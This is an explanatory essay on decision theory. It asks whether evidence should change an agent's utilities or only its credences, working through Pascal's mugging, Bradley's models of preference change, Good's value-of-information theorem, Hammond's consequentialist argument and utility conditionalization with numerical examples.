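# Should a utility function stay fixed when beliefs change?

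## Credence, utility and the mugger's offer

Decision theory is the study of how the choices of an agent, usually a person, should fit with the agent's beliefs and values. Credences are numbers that measure how strongly the agent believes things, and utilities are numbers that measure how much the agent values possible outcomes. On the standard account, an agent who learns something new revises the credences and leaves the utilities as they were. Rival accounts allow the utilities to change too. Pascal's mugging is a good test of these accounts because in it a stranger with almost no credibility promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify paying him.

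### Expected utility

A possible world is a way things could be, complete in every detail the agent might care about. A proposition, such as that it will rain this afternoon, corresponds to the set of worlds where it is true. A credence is the agent's degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The credences of all the worlds add up to 1. An act is something the agent can choose to do, and a state is a fact outside the agent's control, like the weather. Together they produce an outcome, and a utility function assigns a number to each fully specified outcome.

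To find the expected utility of an act A, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome o by the probability of that outcome given the act, and adds up the products:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

The orthodox rule is to choose the act for which this sum is greatest.

R. A. Briggs gives an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. A walker has a credence of 0.6 in rain and must decide whether to take an umbrella. Taking it means staying dry but encumbered whatever the weather, which has utility 5. Leaving it at home means getting wet if it rains (utility 0) and walking dry and free if it does not (utility 10). The walker should take the umbrella, because taking it has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the utilities are instead 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, the walker ranks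 the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. Choice under uncertainty therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as on the ranking of outcomes.

Utilities have no natural zero or unit. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares them with temperatures. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so it is meaningless to call the second temperature twice the first. It is likewise meaningless to call one outcome twice as good as another unless somebody has first said where zero lies. Two utilities are set by convention, and the agent's attitude to gambles then determines the rest.

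Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson's *Decision Theory* (2015), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how to derive utilities from preferences among lotteries. In their example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 3/4. Changing the first two values to 1 and 5 makes Bangkok 4, but the new scale represents the same preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that this method yields a utility function for any agent whose preferences among lotteries meet a few conditions, one of which rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

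Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, never changes which act is best. Someone who reports that every outcome has become ten units better has therefore not reported a change of values. A real change has to alter the gaps between outcomes relative to one another, so any proposal that evidence should change an agent's utilities has to be about those relative gaps.

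### What hearing an offer does to a credence

The standard rule for revising credences is conditionalization. An agent who learns E, and nothing beyond E, should set the new credence in any proposition X by dividing the old credence in X and E together by the old credence in E:

P_new(X) = P(X and E) / P(E)

The agent sets its credence in every world where E is false to 0, then multiplies its remaining credences by the same factor so that they add up to 1 again. This preserves their ratios. The credences before the update are the agent's prior, and those after it are its posterior.

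In a simple case without magic, an agent about to go out for the evening has a credence of 0.9 that nobody will make an offer, 0.099 that a liar will, and 0.001 that a genuine mugger will. An agent who accepts the offer gives up 1 unit of utility now and is promised 500 later, which a genuine mugger delivers in full and a liar doesn't deliver at all.

| What happens | Credence before | Credence after hearing an offer | Utility if the agent pays | Utility if the agent refuses |
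|---|---|---|---|---|
| No offer | 0.9 | 0 | (nobody to pay) | 0 |
| A liar's offer | 0.099 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| A genuine offer | 0.001 | 0.01 | 499 | 0 |

A stranger then makes the offer. The prior credence in hearing some offer was 0.099 + 0.001 = 0.1, so the credence that the offer is genuine is now 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01. It has risen tenfold because the evidence ruled out an evening with no offer, which accounted for most of the agent's earlier doubt. The credence in a liar's offer has also risen tenfold, so the odds against this stranger being honest are still 99 to 1, the same as for any stranger who makes an offer.

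At the new credence, paying has an expected utility of 0.01 × 500 − 1 = 4, while refusing has an expected utility of 0. An expected-utility maximizer therefore pays, despite knowing that they will almost certainly lose the money.

Compare an agent who has to hand over the 1 unit before leaving the house, whether or not anyone turns up to take the credit for it. For that agent the sum is 0.001 × 500 − 1 = −0.5, and paying is a mistake. The payoffs are the same and only the credence differs. (A rule of paying only when asked is different again, since it costs nothing on quiet evenings, and choosing such rules by the prior is one of the rivals to the standard view.)

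Evidential decision theorists read P_A(o) as the credence in the outcome conditional on doing A, while causal decision theorists count only what A would bring about. The two readings differ when an act is evidence of a state it does not cause. Handing money to a stranger is not evidence that he is honest, so both readings give 4 here.

### Two things called utility

If the walker's credence in rain was only 0.2 before the forecast, leaving the umbrella at home had an expected utility of 8, against 5 for taking it. The forecast raises the credence to 0.6, which lowers the expected utility of leaving it to 4, so the walker takes the umbrella. The utilities 5, 0 and 10 have not changed, because the walker dislikes getting wet and carrying things exactly as much as before, even though in ordinary speech the umbrella has become more valuable.

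So the word "utility" covers two things. One is the value of a fully specified outcome, which settles everything the agent cares about. The other is the value of an act, an object or a piece of news, which leaves much of this open, so its value depends on how the agent expects the open questions to turn out. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz calls the first the agent's intrinsic utility function and points out that any such function is compatible with any credences. He derives the second from the first together with the credences. Richard Jeffrey calls the second desirability, which is the average utility of the worlds where a proposition is true, weighted by credence.

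Schwarz gives an example in which a change in belief changes the value of being in pain, while the underlying utilities stay fixed. Imagine someone who cares only about being free of pain and being admired. Being admired and free of pain has utility 5, being neither in pain nor admired has 0, being in pain but admired has 1, and being in pain without admiration has −5. If the person thinks that someone in pain has an even chance of being admired, the value of being in pain is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. If the person comes to think that the chance is nine in ten, the value rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, and they would now rather be in pain than be neither in pain nor admired.

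Many everyday changes of mind are of this sort. A person wants an invitation to a party, stops wanting it on hearing that Bob is going, then wants it again on hearing about the free beer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the case of someone who buys fluoride toothpaste because they believe fluoride prevents cavities, and stops buying it when they no longer believe this. It distinguishes such cases from changes in the basic evaluations themselves, as when someone grows tired of a favourite mustard and starts to like another brand better, which can happen without any change in their beliefs about the mustard.

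The distinction matters because the claim that utilities should respond to evidence can be trivial or controversial, depending on which values it refers to. Everyone agrees that derived values change when credences do. Hearing the stranger's offer, for example, turned handing over 1 unit from a bad bet into a good one. But people disagree about whether evidence should ever change the −1 and the 499. It is therefore clearer to use "utility function" only for the numbers attached to complete outcomes.

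### The mugging

Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) tells the best-known version of the story as a dialogue. A mugger stops Blaise Pascal in a dark alley, realizes he has forgotten his gun, and offers a deal instead. If Pascal hands over his wallet now, the mugger will bring him double its contents tomorrow. Pascal declines. He also declines an offer of ten times the contents, though he admits to a credence of 1 in 1,000 that the mugger would keep his promise. So the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal sensibly answers that his credence falls as the promised sum grows. His wallet holds 10 livres, and he thinks the mugger is much less likely to bring him 20,000 livres than 100.

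The mugger then changes the currency. He claims to have magical powers from the "Seventh Dimension", with which he can grant any finite amount of utility. Pascal is an expected-utility maximizer who counts happy days of life. Two thousand of them are to him exactly twice as good as one thousand, he does not discount days that lie far in the future, and his utility function has no upper limit. Asked for his credence that the man has such powers and will use them to deliver on any promise, however extravagant, he says 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day to him. A promise of 10 quadrillion days would make the exchange exactly fair. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, which is 10¹⁸, and the sum is

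10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99

The mugger's offer gives Pascal an expected gain of 99 happy days in exchange for one. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

Nothing in the calculation is infinite, as the mugger points out, so the usual objections to infinite rewards in Pascal's Wager do not apply. The mugger concedes that his word is weak evidence but insists that it must count at least slightly in favour of what he says. With stakes this large, even a slight increase in credence greatly raises the expected value of paying. If hearing him out had raised Pascal's credence from 1 in 20 quadrillion to 1 in 10 quadrillion, the conversation alone would have added 50 happy days to that expected value.

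The argument is weakest where Pascal names one credence for any promise at all, before he has heard the promise. A forum post of October 2010, *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem*, set off an argument about that step. One commenter asked what Pascal should think if the mugger, having claimed that he would deliver on anything, then promised only an easy card trick. The chance of seeing the trick is surely good, and better than the chance of receiving quadrillions of days, so Pascal ought to revise his credence once he knows the promise. The post itself contains a reply, which is that Pascal doubts the magic, and the same magic would supply a large reward or a small one. The card trick does show that the credence should depend on the promise, but to justify keeping his wallet Pascal needs the stronger claim that the credence must fall as fast as the promise grows, which the example does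 not establish.

Bostrom notes that various people had been discussing such scenarios informally, and he credits the name to Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to Gwern Branwen's essay *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky's post *Pascal's Mugging* appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias on 19 October 2007. Bostrom's mugger makes a promise, but Yudkowsky's makes a threat. He says that unless he is given five dollars, he will use powers from outside the simulation we live in to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is already 7,625,597,484,987, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

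Yudkowsky chose 3↑↑↑↑3 to challenge a way of setting priors called Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor. Solomonoff induction gives a hypothesis less probability the longer the shortest computer program that describes it. But a very short program can describe 3↑↑↑↑3. Adding an arrow lengthens the description by only a few symbols, so it lowers the probability by a modest factor while increasing the number of victims enormously. Refusing might also save the victims, but unless the probabilities on the two sides cancel exactly, even a tiny difference is multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 and outweighs everything else. Yudkowsky worried that an artificial intelligence built to reason this way would have no instinct to dismiss the mugger. He had no solution that satisfied him, but he said he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay.

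It may matter whether the mugger makes a threat or a promise. According to the 2010 post, an agent who commits in advance to ignoring all blackmail is safe from Yudkowsky's mugger, who makes a threat, but not from Bostrom's, who offers a trade. The victim can also lose more than his wallet. Branwen observes that a mugger who can get ten livres this way can come back until the victim is penniless, or ask him to join a cult.

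Pascal's calculation depends on his credence and his utility function. He was willing to revise his credence when the mugger offered money, and thought 20,000 livres much less likely to arrive than 100. But once he had put his credence at 1 in 10 quadrillion, he kept it there even when the mugger promised a hundred times as many happy days. Neither of them questioned the value he set on a happy day, or on a quadrillion of them. Should evidence change credence or utility, and does the answer affect what one should say to the mugger?

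## The standard view: credences change and utilities do not

The standard view is that evidence should change an agent's credences but not its utility function. The best reason for this is that a utility function measures how good each fully specified world would be if it were actual. The description of a world already includes everything the agent cares about, so no further discovery could make that world better or worse. Evidence bears on which world is actual. Pascal might learn from the mugger that generous magicians are more common than he thought, but he would not learn how good a quadrillion happy days are.

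*Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) quotes the philosopher Richard Bradley's point that we want to be rich, but not if our wealth makes others envious enough to kill us. The orthodox theorist can accept this and still hold that utilities stay fixed, because "being rich" covers different outcomes, such as being rich and safe or being rich and murdered. Someone who hears of murderous neighbours becomes more confident of being rich and murdered, but the utility of each outcome doesn't change.

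Changes of credence explain many other changes in what people want, such as the walker's decision to take an umbrella, but not all of them. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a sociable person who loses all taste for company after receiving a letter about the death of a loved one. The news caused the change, but it was not evidence that parties are dull. An orthodox theorist can accept that this happens and still hold that no evidence ever rationally requires an agent to change the utilities of complete outcomes. This claim is much weaker than the claim that basic tastes never change.

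### Becker's thesis and Bradley's three models

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker made roughly that claim in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), whose title means "there is no disputing about tastes". They proposed to explain behaviour by tastes that don't change over time and are the same for everyone. The assumption that tastes don't change is common even without the assumption that everyone shares them. According to Dietrich and List (2011), standard models of rational choice leave no room for genuine preference change.

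Stigler and Becker took on two hard cases, addiction and fashion. In their account the heroin addict wants euphoria and uses heroin to produce it. Consuming euphoria now runs down a stock of "euphoria capital", which makes euphoria more costly to produce later. If the addict's demand for euphoria hardly falls as the cost rises, heroin use goes up over time while the taste for euphoria stays the same. As for fashion, people who wore shoulder pads in the 1980s wanted social distinction. They want it still, but shoulder pads no longer provide it. (Only the fashion story turns on what people believe. The addict's costs have gone up whether or not the addict has learned anything.)

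In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009), Richard Bradley asks how well fixed tastes can explain behaviour in general. He compares three models that differ in what they allow to change.

In the classical conditioning model, only the agent's information changes, while fundamental beliefs and fundamental desires stay fixed. The agent learns a proposition for certain and conditionalizes on it, and every change of preference follows from that. The walker with the umbrella and the agent who decides to pay after hearing the small offer both fit this model.

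The Jeffrey conditioning model, named after Richard Jeffrey, also allows prior beliefs to change, while fundamental desires stay fixed. It covers experiences that shift credences without making anything certain. Let C₁, C₂ and so on be a partition, a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. The agent's credences in these propositions shift, and the credence in any other proposition X becomes

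P_new(X) = Σ P(X | Cᵢ) × P_new(Cᵢ)

Suppose the stranger speaks on a noisy street, and the agent's credence that he made an offer rises only to 0.8. The agent's credence that he made a genuine offer is then 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. If the agent loses the coin whether or not the stranger made a genuine offer, paying has an expected utility of 0.008 × 500 − 1 = 3, compared with 4 if the agent had heard him clearly.

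Generalized conditioning lets information, prior beliefs and fundamental desires all change. It combines the formula above with one for desirability, which Strohmaier and Messerli set out. Writing V for desirability, the new value of X is

V_new(X) = Σ [V(X | Cᵢ) + V_new(Cᵢ)] × P_new(Cᵢ | X)

Here V(X | Cᵢ) is the amount that X adds to the value of Cᵢ, and the agent carries this amount over from before. The agent revises the value of each Cᵢ, adds what X contributes, and averages over the ways X could be true. Suppose the agent has heard the offer clearly and comes to detest being cheated, so that the value of losing the coin to a liar falls from −1 to −6. Paying a genuine mugger is still worth 499. The value of paying is now 0.99 × (−6) + 0.01 × 499 = −0.95, so the agent refuses, although no credence has changed.

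An observer who saw only the refusal could not tell that a desire had changed, because an agent with the old utilities would also refuse if their credence in the stranger's honesty fell below 1 in 500. Observing more of the agent's choices can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a friend offers the agent a bet for 1 unit that returns 200 if the stranger is genuine. If the bet loses, nobody has cheated the agent. At a credence of 0.01, the bet is worth 0.01 × 200 − 1 = 1, and the agent should take it. At a credence of 0.001, it is worth −0.8, and the agent should refuse it.

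Becker's thesis requires models with fixed desires to explain every case, and heroin fits it poorly. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that the drug acts on the nervous system, where preferences are located, so it would be surprising if it left all of them unchanged. Explanations that keep tastes fixed also need extra assumptions, such as a stock of euphoria capital. Bradley, whom Strohmaier and Messerli quote, replies to Stigler and Becker that the changes of belief needed to keep tastes fixed may be just as ad hoc as changes of taste, and no better supported by evidence. That seems right as an objection to the claim that fixed tastes explain every case. But the example of fashion shows that it is still worth looking for a hidden change of belief before concluding that tastes have changed.

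Generalized conditioning takes a change of desire as given and determines what else must change with it, so it gives no rule for when to change a desire. Bradley's earlier paper *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007) treats changes of preference as a matter of judgement and of making up one's mind, not as the mechanical output of fixed desires plus information. Grüne-Yanoff's *Preference change and conservatism* criticizes the Bayesian model as unrealistic and for omitting an important mechanism of change. But even if the model were complete, it would establish only that a rational agent can have changing desires, not that evidence ever demands the change.

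### The value of free information

Two arguments are meant to show that a rational agent's utilities should stay fixed. One starts from a theorem in I. J. Good's "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967). Good proved that an agent who can get information for free before making a decision should never expect to do worse by getting it. Leonard Savage had already given a version in 1954. The editor's preamble to Frank Ramsey's "Weight or the Value of Knowledge" (1990) credits Ramsey with a proof in a note he left unpublished. "Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence" (2024) traces the argument to a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

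Let E₁, …, Eₙ be the possible results of an inquiry, exactly one of which is true, and let EU(A | Eᵢ) be the expected utility of act A by the credences the agent will have after learning Eᵢ. Then

max_A EU(A) ≤ Σ P(Eᵢ) × max_A EU(A | Eᵢ)

The left side is the value of choosing now, and the right side is the value, as the agent now expects it, of choosing after the result is in. For the proof, let A* be the best act without the information. Its expected utility is the average of its expected utilities given each result:

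EU(A*) = Σ P(Eᵢ) × EU(A* | Eᵢ)

For each result Eᵢ, the expected utility of A* is no higher than that of the best act given that result, so EU(A* | Eᵢ) ≤ max_A EU(A | Eᵢ). Multiplying both sides by P(Eᵢ) and summing over the results gives the inequality. The two sides are equal only if a single act is best whatever the result, in which case the information could not have improved the decision.

In the small offer, an agent who must decide before leaving the house whether to hand over the coin should keep it, which is worth 0. An agent who can wait to see whether anyone makes an offer will hand it over if someone does, which is worth 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 in advance. If the agent could also find out for free whether the stranger was genuine, the value would rise to 0.001 × 499 = 0.499. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to agents who update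 by Jeffrey conditioning, which does not require learning anything for certain.

The proof assumes that inquiring does not itself lower the agent's utility or change what the acts lead to. It also assumes that the agent will later choose an act using the same utility function it now uses to judge that choice. If learning will change the agent's utilities, the information can do harm by the agent's current utilities, even if the inquiry itself does not.

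Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.5 that her house stands on a bed of gravel. Keeping the house has utility 6 whether or not there is gravel. A quarry company would buy it for a share of whatever it digs up, so selling has utility 10 if there is gravel and 0 if there is none. The company offers her a free survey, but she expects that a month of surveyors and talk of prices will end her attachment to the house. Keeping it would then have utility −2, and she would sell even if the survey found no gravel.

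| What happens | Gravel (0.5) | No gravel (0.5) | Expected utility, by her present values |
|---|---|---|---|
| No survey, she keeps the house | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| No survey, she sells | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Survey, attachment unchanged, she sells only if there is gravel | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Survey, attachment lost, she sells either way | 10 | 0 | 5 |

If her values stayed the same, the survey would raise her expected utility from 6 to 8. Because they will change, it lowers her expected utility to 5, so she should turn it down. The harm comes entirely from losing the attachment. If she lost it without a survey, she would also sell, with the same loss of 1. Once the attachment is gone, the survey is worthless to her because she will sell regardless of what it finds.

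### Paying to undo one's own plans

The other argument is that an agent with shifting utilities may spend resources undoing her own earlier choices. In January someone holds a ticket for a football match in June. She would rather go to the opera, so she pays 5 to exchange it for an opera ticket. By June her tastes have changed, and she pays another 5 to change back. She now has her original ticket and is 10 poorer, which is worse by both her January and her June utilities than never having exchanged it.

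This loss requires poor foresight as well as a change of taste. If she had known in January what she would want in June, she would have kept the first 5. But foresight does not prevent every loss. In *Rationality in Economics*, the economist Peter Hammond gives Odysseus a choice between staying out of earshot of the Sirens and sailing close enough to hear their song. If he sails close, he can then either carry on past or steer for the rocks. In advance, he would most like to hear the song and sail past, and would least like to hit the rocks. Once he hears the song, he prefers the rocks. A naive Odysseus plans to sail past and is shipwrecked, while a sophisticated one foresees this and stays out of earshot, missing the song.

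Suppose that even under the spell, Odysseus would rather hear the song and sail past than never hear it. Then if he keeps his distance, he gets an outcome that, both before the song and during it, he ranks below hearing it and sailing past. In the legend, Odysseus does better because he finds another option, which is to have his crew tie him to the mast.

Some changes of taste cause no such trouble. In *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, Selden and Wei (2015) study people who plan their consumption of a single good over time while their tastes change. The paper finds conditions under which naive and sophisticated planners choose the same plan, do not want to revise it, and behave as if their tastes were fixed.

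Hammond gave a much more general argument in 1988. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, posted a plain-language summary of it that the language model Claude Opus 5 had written and that Hammond called very good. The argument is about decision trees, diagrams that show an agent's successive choices and the events between them. It has three main premises:

- Consequentialism: if two trees put the same consequences within reach, acceptable behaviour must lead to the same consequences in both.
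- Consistency: what is acceptable at a choice point depends only on the part of the tree that lies ahead.
- Unrestricted domain: the agent's rule for choosing covers every finite tree that one could build from the given consequences.

Hammond derives from these premises a preference ranking for each event. Each ranking is complete and transitive, and obeys the independence axiom of expected utility theory. If preferences are also continuous, the agent must maximize expected utility.

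Odysseus violates these premises. If he could choose once and for all among the three consequences, he would hear the song and sail past. The two-stage tree offers the same three consequences, so consequentialism requires him to do the same there, but he does not. The consistency premise adds little. Hammond himself calls it almost a tautology and notes that even the naive agent satisfies it. That agent's plans go wrong, but its behaviour at each point is the same whether one looks at the whole tree or only at what lies ahead.

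But Hammond assumes that a single rule of choice applies to every decision tree, whether Odysseus faces it before or after the song. Someone who thinks that tastes can rationally change will say that Odysseus needs two rules, because his tastes differ at the two times. Hammond comes close to saying this when he describes the case as a game between two agents with different tastes. His premises rule out a change of taste by requiring one rule, so the theorem does not show that such a change is irrational.

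Hammond must also assume that the utilities of consequences do not depend on the state of the world. The three main premises allow someone to prefer tea to ice cream if it snows and ice cream to tea if it is hot. The 1988 argument therefore adds a premise of state independence to get a single utility function. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, still adds a version of this premise, which requires the rankings for the separate states to be parts of one universal ranking.

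Savage's older treatment of conditional preference leaves a similar gap. For Savage, an agent prefers act f to act g given E if she would now prefer f to g after both had been altered to give the same outcome wherever E is false. She has this preference before learning E, so we need a further assumption to infer what she will prefer after learning it.

### Does a foreseen change have to be a mistake?

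The house-owner judges the survey by the values she has now. If she accepts it anyway and loses her attachment, she will be glad of the survey, because by her new values keeping the house would have been worth −2 and selling it was worth 5 on average. Good's reasoning gives her a reason to refuse it beforehand, but not to keep the house once she has stopped wanting it.

A defender of fixed utilities can reply that a standard argument for conditionalization has the same form. Pettigrew (2019) explains in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?* that an agent should expect, given her prior credences, that the posteriors she gets by conditionalizing will guide her later choices best. The argument extends easily to utilities. Whatever the agent learns, the act that is best according to her conditionalized credences and present utilities is at least as good, by her present lights,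 as the act that any other credences and utilities would select. If this makes it irrational not to conditionalize, it seems it should also make it irrational to change one's utilities.

There are two good answers to this. First, conditionalization has other support. Pettigrew also discusses arguments that evaluate credences by how well they do epistemically, regardless of what anybody wants. No similar argument is available for a taste for houses or opera, unless there are facts about value for it to get right or wrong. Second, the argument concerns plans. Pettigrew notes that getting from the right plan to a rule about what one actually does later requires an extra assumption, such as that a rational agent must follow through on a plan. Somebody who doubts that utilities must stay fixed will doubt that assumption in the case of utilities. And a person whose tastes change unexpectedly may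 have had no plan about them.

The extended argument is also weaker than it looks, because it only concerns which acts the agent chooses. Different credences paired with different utilities can lead to the same choices, so the argument does not rule out proposals to update utilities instead of credences.

Strohmaier and Messerli report three reasons Grüne-Yanoff gives for being slow to change one's preferences: revising them takes mental effort, people have often worked hard to form the ones they have, and long-term plans and personal identity depend on some stability. These are reasons for caution, but a person could accept all of them and still reasonably come to prefer philosophy to accountancy.

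The arguments from information and from planning show that an agent often has reason to prevent or prepare for a change in her values that she foresees and does not welcome, but they do not show that her later values are irrational. A better argument for keeping utilities fixed when evidence arrives is that evidence cannot add anything to a fully specified world. The strength of that argument depends on what the specification includes.

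### Describing outcomes more finely

Any apparent change of utility will disappear if one describes the outcomes in enough detail. If someone values an outcome o at u₁(o) on Monday and at u₂(o) on Tuesday, we can replace o with two outcomes, o-on-Monday and o-on-Tuesday, with utilities u₁(o) and u₂(o). The new utility function is the same on both days. In the case of the house, "keeping a house she loves" has utility 6 and "keeping a house she no longer loves" has utility −2, and on this description neither utility ever changed.

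Sometimes it is better to divide the outcomes more finely. A person who wants soup in January and ice cream in July has not changed values, since in both months they want warm food when they are cold and cold food when they are hot. But if a theorist may always divide up the outcomes after seeing what somebody chose, no behaviour could ever count as a change of utility, and the standard view may be empty.

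The view has some content if the agent must also hold the finer utilities at the earlier time. Suppose the house-owner can accept a package in which she gets the survey and a friend gets a veto that will force her to keep the house if there is no gravel. If she now gives keeping the house a utility of 6, whatever she may feel later, the package is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 to her, and she should give up as much as 2 units of utility for it. If she already gives a utility of −2 to keeping a house she no longer loves, the package is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4, and she should refuse it even if she has to give up nothing for it. Similarly, if Odysseus had thought all along that steering for the rocks is best for a man under the spell, he would not have wanted the ropes.

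New information cannot explain every apparent change of taste. In the proof of Good's theorem, the present expected utility of an act equals the average of the expected utilities it will have after each possible result. An agent who conditionalizes and keeps her utilities fixed therefore cannot be certain that learning will make an act look better than it does now. A teenager, however, might be certain that a month of smoking will make her want cigarettes more than she does today. She is then expecting a change in herself or her circumstances, not just good news about cigarettes. The theorist has to either include that change in the outcomes or accept that the teenager's tastes will change.

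If she wanted protection against her later self, a theorist could divide the outcomes again and treat the protection as something she values for its own sake. Strohmaier and Messerli endorse Dietrich and List's objection that continuing to divide outcomes keeps tastes fixed only by attributing to the agent more beliefs and preferences, about a much larger set of alternatives, than people plausibly have.

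Finer outcomes also cause trouble for Hammond's argument. According to the summary Grilo posted, the consequences must include anything that ought to affect a decision, even regret or the process of deciding. But the premise of an unrestricted domain requires a rule for every decision tree that can be built from those consequences. If "keeping a house she loves" is a consequence, there must be a tree in which she can choose it after the survey has made her stop loving the house, and it is hard to see what she would be choosing.

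## Updating utilities in place of credences

Expected utility is a sum of credences multiplied by utilities, so an agent could in principle account for evidence by changing either factor. The philosopher Olav Vassend, in *Why change your beliefs rather than your desires?* (2021), points out that nothing in the formal theory prevents an agent from keeping the probability function fixed and updating the utility function. He adds that there are good arguments for updating utilities, not just probabilities. He argues that nothing justifies updating beliefs but not desires in light of evidence, though he thinks this conclusion raises its own puzzle.

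The answer is strange, because a stranger's offer seems to give no information about what a coin is worth. Whether the answer is also wrong depends partly on how the substitution works.

### Keeping the prior and changing the utilities

Suppose an agent with prior P and utility function U learns E for certain. Instead of conditionalizing, the agent keeps P and adopts a new utility function:

U_E(w) = U(w) / P(E) if E is true in world w

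U_E(w) = 0 if E is false in world w

A good name for this is utility conditionalization, a term that Michael Nielsen uses in the title of *Preference Change and Utility Conditionalization* (2022).

Write A(s) for the world that results if the agent does A in state s. With the old credences and the new utilities, the expected utility of A is

Σ P(s) × U_E(A(s)) = Σ_{s in E} P(s) × U(A(s)) / P(E) = Σ P(s | E) × U(A(s))

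The last expression is what an agent who conditionalized would calculate. The two agents therefore give every act the same value. In the small offer, P(E) is 0.1, so the new rule multiplies the utilities in the offer worlds by ten:

| What happens | Credence (unchanged) | Old utility of paying | New utility of paying | Credence × new utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No offer | 0.9 | (nobody to pay) | 0 | 0 |
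| A liar's offer | 0.099 | −1 | −10 | −0.99 |
| A genuine offer | 0.001 | 499 | 4,990 | 4.99 |

Paying is worth 4.99 − 0.99 = 4, and refusing is worth 0, exactly as before.

Dividing by P(E) makes the numbers match but doesn't change the agent's choice. An agent who skipped the division would value paying at 0.4 and refusing at 0, and would still pay. Every act gets a utility of zero in the worlds that E rules out, so the agent in effect stops caring about those worlds. Any other constant in place of zero would have the same effect.

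One can also leave both functions alone and change the sum. In *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization*, a blog post, Richard Pettigrew defends a rule he calls maximizing evidentially truncated subjective expected utility. It uses the prior credences and the original utilities but adds up the products only over the worlds that fit the evidence:

Σ_{w in E} P(w) × U(w)

On this rule paying in the small offer is worth 0.4 and refusing 0. The weights no longer add up to 1, which was one reason the philosopher Dmitri Gallow had doubted that the usual justifications for maximizing expected utility could support it. Pettigrew answers by adapting a theorem from Martin Peterson (2004) and Kenny Easwaran (2014). The theorem takes credences and utilities as given and asks how to build preferences out of them. Besides requiring that the preferences be reflexive and transitive, it has three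 conditions:

- Dominance: if one option is better than another in every world that fits the evidence, the agent prefers it.
- Grain invariance: describing the worlds more finely makes no difference to the ranking.
- Trade-off indifference: if two options differ only in two equally probable worlds that fit the evidence, and each is better than the other by the same amount in one of them, the agent is indifferent.

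Only the truncated sum satisfies all of these. Gallow pointed out a consequence in a comment on the post. Suppose the evidence implies that some trapped miners are in shaft A, but a rescuer has not updated on it and still thinks shaft B is just as likely. Covering neither shaft has the highest expected utility by the rescuer's actual credences. Under the truncated rule, the rescuer should cover shaft A, because that is better in every world the evidence leaves open. Pettigrew accepts that maximizing expected utility by one's actual credences is irrational in such a case, since having those credences is already a failure to respond to evidence.

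So an agent can account for the evidence by changing the credences, the utilities or the range of the sum, and choose the same act in each case. But this equivalence assumes that the prior credence in E is the same whichever act the agent chooses. Evidential decision theorists weight outcomes by credences conditional on the act, so for them the assumption can fail.

Suppose a woman has received a letter warning about her health. Her prior credence that she would get one was 0.9 supposing she joins a gym, 0.3 supposing she doesn't, and 0.6 overall. Given the letter, joining is worth 2 to her and not joining is worth 4. If she conditionalizes, she does not join. If she updates her utilities instead, joining is worth (0.9 / 0.6) × 2 = 3 and not joining is worth (0.3 / 0.6) × 4 = 2, so she joins. Her new utility function makes worlds without a letter worse than worlds with one, so she favors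 joining as evidence of a letter, even though she already has it.

Her choice also depends on where she set zero. If she had first subtracted 5 from all her utilities, which would not have changed her values, joining would score −4.5 and not joining −0.5, so she would stay at home. In Jeffrey's theory, where acts have credences too, offsetting a change in credences with a change in utilities requires a different formula, the Jeffrey-Bolker transformation. The problem does not arise for causal decision theorists, because nothing the woman does now can affect whether the letter came.

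### Counting the same evidence twice

If there are good arguments for updating utilities as well as credences, an agent might update both on the same evidence. This does no harm when the agent learns E for certain. In the small offer, paying would be worth 0.99 × (−10) + 0.01 × 4,990 = 40 and refusing would still be worth 0. Every value is ten times too large, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

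With uncertain evidence it does matter. When credences shift across a partition C₁, C₂ and so on, Jeffrey conditioning multiplies the credence in each world of Cᵢ by

rᵢ = P_new(Cᵢ) / P(Cᵢ)

Instead of updating credences, an agent can keep the old ones and multiply the utility of each world in Cᵢ by rᵢ. Either change alone gives the right expected utilities. Making both changes multiplies each product of credence and utility by rᵢ twice.

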